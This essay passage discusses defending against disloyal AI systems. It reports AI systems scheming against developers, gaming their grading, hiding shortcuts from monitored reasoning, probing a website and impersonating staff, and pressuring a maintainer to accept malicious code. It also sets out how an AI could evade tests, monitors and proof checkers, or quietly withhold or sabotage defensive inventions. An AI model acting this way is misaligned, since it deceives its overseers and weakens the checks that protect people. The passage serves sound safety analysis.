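Developers can also test whether a model betrays them when given the chance. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google's new model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. In rare cases during training, it did try to game its grading. The sabotage result is more directly relevant to enforcers than Vaid's experiments are, because an enforcer would often be able to weaken the systems that monitor AIs, including itself.

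*Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes tests of this kind that Google DeepMind built for three earlier models. In one test, the model reviews real internal code, including an upgrade to the AI that monitors for scheming (covert work against the developers). A disloyal model could find an excuse to undo the upgrade. None of the three schemed unless the researchers added prompts that gave it a hidden goal or encouraged it to think about its situation.

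If a model takes the bait without such a prompt, that is strong evidence of disloyalty. Refusal is weaker evidence of loyalty, partly because the model may have recognized the test. *AutoHoney*, another Google DeepMind study, found that models usually scheme less when they recognize a test. It also found that whether a model had a goal affected its scheming more than which goal it had. Even a prompt to promote mechanical pencils produced substantial scheming. An enforcer that passed its tests might therefore behave differently after its owner, or an intruder, gave it a new goal.

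A limited number of tests also cannot rule out rare sabotage. If a model passes 1,000 independent tests, its developers can be about 95% confident that it would commit sabotage less than 0.3% of the time under the same conditions. An enforcer that faced a million similar choices could still commit sabotage almost 3,000 times. This estimate also doesn't apply to a model that waits for an opportunity no test can offer, such as real control of a country's defenses. In the earlier tests, models given goals in their prompts schemed more when they had a better opportunity.

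People could also read an enforcer's written reasoning for signs of disloyalty, but this check can fail. Dragan and Popa describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The shortcuts it openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Developers who punish an enforcer for writing down disloyal thoughts might only teach it to leave them out.

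An AI that behaves well in its developer's own tests may still misbehave elsewhere. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that in October, agents from an outside alignment test probed its site and impersonated its staff, though they got no private data. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4 Argon安全测试失控* (2026) identifies them as Gemini 4 Argon agents that had been told never to give up.

### When AIs build the barriers

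People will probably rely on AIs to design many hardened defenses too. Abram Demski, commenting on Buterin's essay, objects that in AI 2027 AIs would invent all the new defensive technology, and the best AIs all belong to one coalition. If a defense would block their takeover, those AIs could fail to invent it or produce a poor version.

Davidson suggested a way to catch an AI that holds back on defensive work. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts draw up their own list separately. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the company would have reason to be suspicious and could train the AI to do better. Kokotajlo expects an AI to get around this by making a show of funding many defensive projects except the ones that would stop it. He thinks some people would notice the gaps but couldn't convince enough others that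 the AI was acting in bad faith. He conceded that this would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI, and Davidson conceded that a company probably wouldn't go to this much trouble.

If an AI withholds its inventions, people can still produce air filters, respirators, hand-operated valves and stocks of food, because they already know how. Withholding matters most for defenses that people couldn't invent themselves, such as a treatment for an unfamiliar germ. A defense that the AI deliberately weakens is more dangerous than one it withholds, because people may rely on it.

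For software, people can demand a mathematical proof and check it with a program small enough to inspect. The core of HOL Light, a long-established proof system, is about 400 lines long. Ruthenis expects a superintelligence to exploit bugs in the checkers, or to make people misunderstand what a tool does. The bugs look manageable, since different teams can write several checkers before such an AI exists, and a false proof would have to get past all of them. The misunderstandings are harder to prevent, since no checker can verify that the AI has proved the right thing.

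Rival suppliers can look for flaws that a proof doesn't cover. If three independent reviewers each have a 70% chance of spotting a planted flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 97%. Vaid's reviewer suggests that AIs can do this job even when the builder is a copy of the same model. But the reviewers might share a blind spot or deliberately keep quiet, which brings back the dispute between Finnveden and Davidson. Demski points out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods and data. Anderson wants monitors to come from a different model family than the agents they watch, which would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

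Davidson sees another advantage in having several suppliers. If barriers work, people would be much safer even if only one company had learned to make trustworthy AIs, because that company could build defenses against the other companies' AIs. He takes this as a reason not to merge all advanced AI work into one project. Kokotajlo would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. A three-month delay matters less for a barrier than for an enforcer, because a slightly older AI can still design a good barrier, such as an air filter.

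Physical tests work well for simple equipment. An engineer can test a filter, no matter who designed it, by blowing particles through it and counting how many come out the other side. Viliam, another commenter, imagines an AI that creates a deadly virus along with filtering technology that stops every virus except that one. This would be hard to do with an ordinary filter, which catches particles mainly by their size and motion. It would be much easier with a vaccine or a genetic sensor, because nobody can test those against a germ that only the AI knows about.

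Equipment with software can also behave differently during tests. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars whose software recognized official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. Researchers exposed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Inspectors could similarly test lamps and pumps in use, without warning, but a device that waits for a secret signal would pass even those tests. Leaving out the software and the network connection is safer where the equipment can work without them.

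The most reliable approach is to build barriers before the most capable AIs exist. People, or AIs too weak to hide a flaw in the work, could install filters and stockpile spare parts now. This doesn't work as well for software, which needs regular updates and may contain accidental flaws that a stronger AI can find. People would also have to avoid handing all the maintenance to newer AIs, which could weaken defenses that older ones had built honestly.

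### What betrayal costs

When an enforcer changes sides, people lose its strength and the attacker gains it. In the middle version of the earlier contest model, three enforcers with 1,000 units of strength each, fighting together against an attacker with 2,000, have a 77% chance of winning. That chance falls to 50% if one enforcer breaks down, and to 23% if it joins the attacker instead. The real loss would probably be greater, because that enforcer would also know the defenders' plans and already have access to their computers.

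A sabotaged defensive layer usually does no more harm than a missing one. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting past each of five independent layers, making one useless raises the chance of getting past all five from 3% to 6%, the same as if nobody had built that layer. However, people who trusted the layer might take extra risks, such as keeping schools open during an epidemic because they believed the filters worked. A disloyal AI that had built all five layers could make them all useless, but it would still need a separate weapon to attack with.

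Some barriers, though, can be used to attack the people they protect. Software that many organizations share is the clearest case, because it may contain a backdoor. In 2020, investigators discovered that Russian intelligence had added one to an update of SolarWinds Orion, a program that organizations used to monitor their networks. About 18,000 customers installed the update, which could let the attackers into their networks. An AI has already tried something similar. Anderson reports that during cybersecurity testing by Britain's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code.

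Medical defenses can also be worse than nothing. In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin expects advanced technology to produce a wearable device that makes and injects treatments in real time to protect the wearer from infections and poisons. Kokotajlo replied that if the only superintelligences were misaligned, they would develop these devices and sabotage them when it suited their plans. A disloyal AI that controlled the devices could poison everyone who wore one, which it couldn't do with an air filter.

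Surveillance is a third exception, and it threatens people's control more than their lives. A network that tracks infections could also show its operator who attends political meetings. Viliam imagines an AI that keeps a list of everyone who uses protective filters so it can kill them by other means. The hardware permits proposed for robots carry a similar risk, because whoever controls the signing key can decide which robots work. Designers can reduce these risks by making sensors report only the germs they find, without names or locations, and by splitting important keys among several people.

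The exceptions suggest that the harm a disloyal protector could do depends more on its powers than on whether it is a barrier or an enforcer. For instance, a guardrail like the one LawZero is developing can only block the actions of one organization's AI. If it became disloyal, it could let an attack through or stop useful work, but it couldn't seize anyone else's servers. An enforcer that hunts rogue AIs around the world needs broader powers, because it has to enter computers without their owners' permission.
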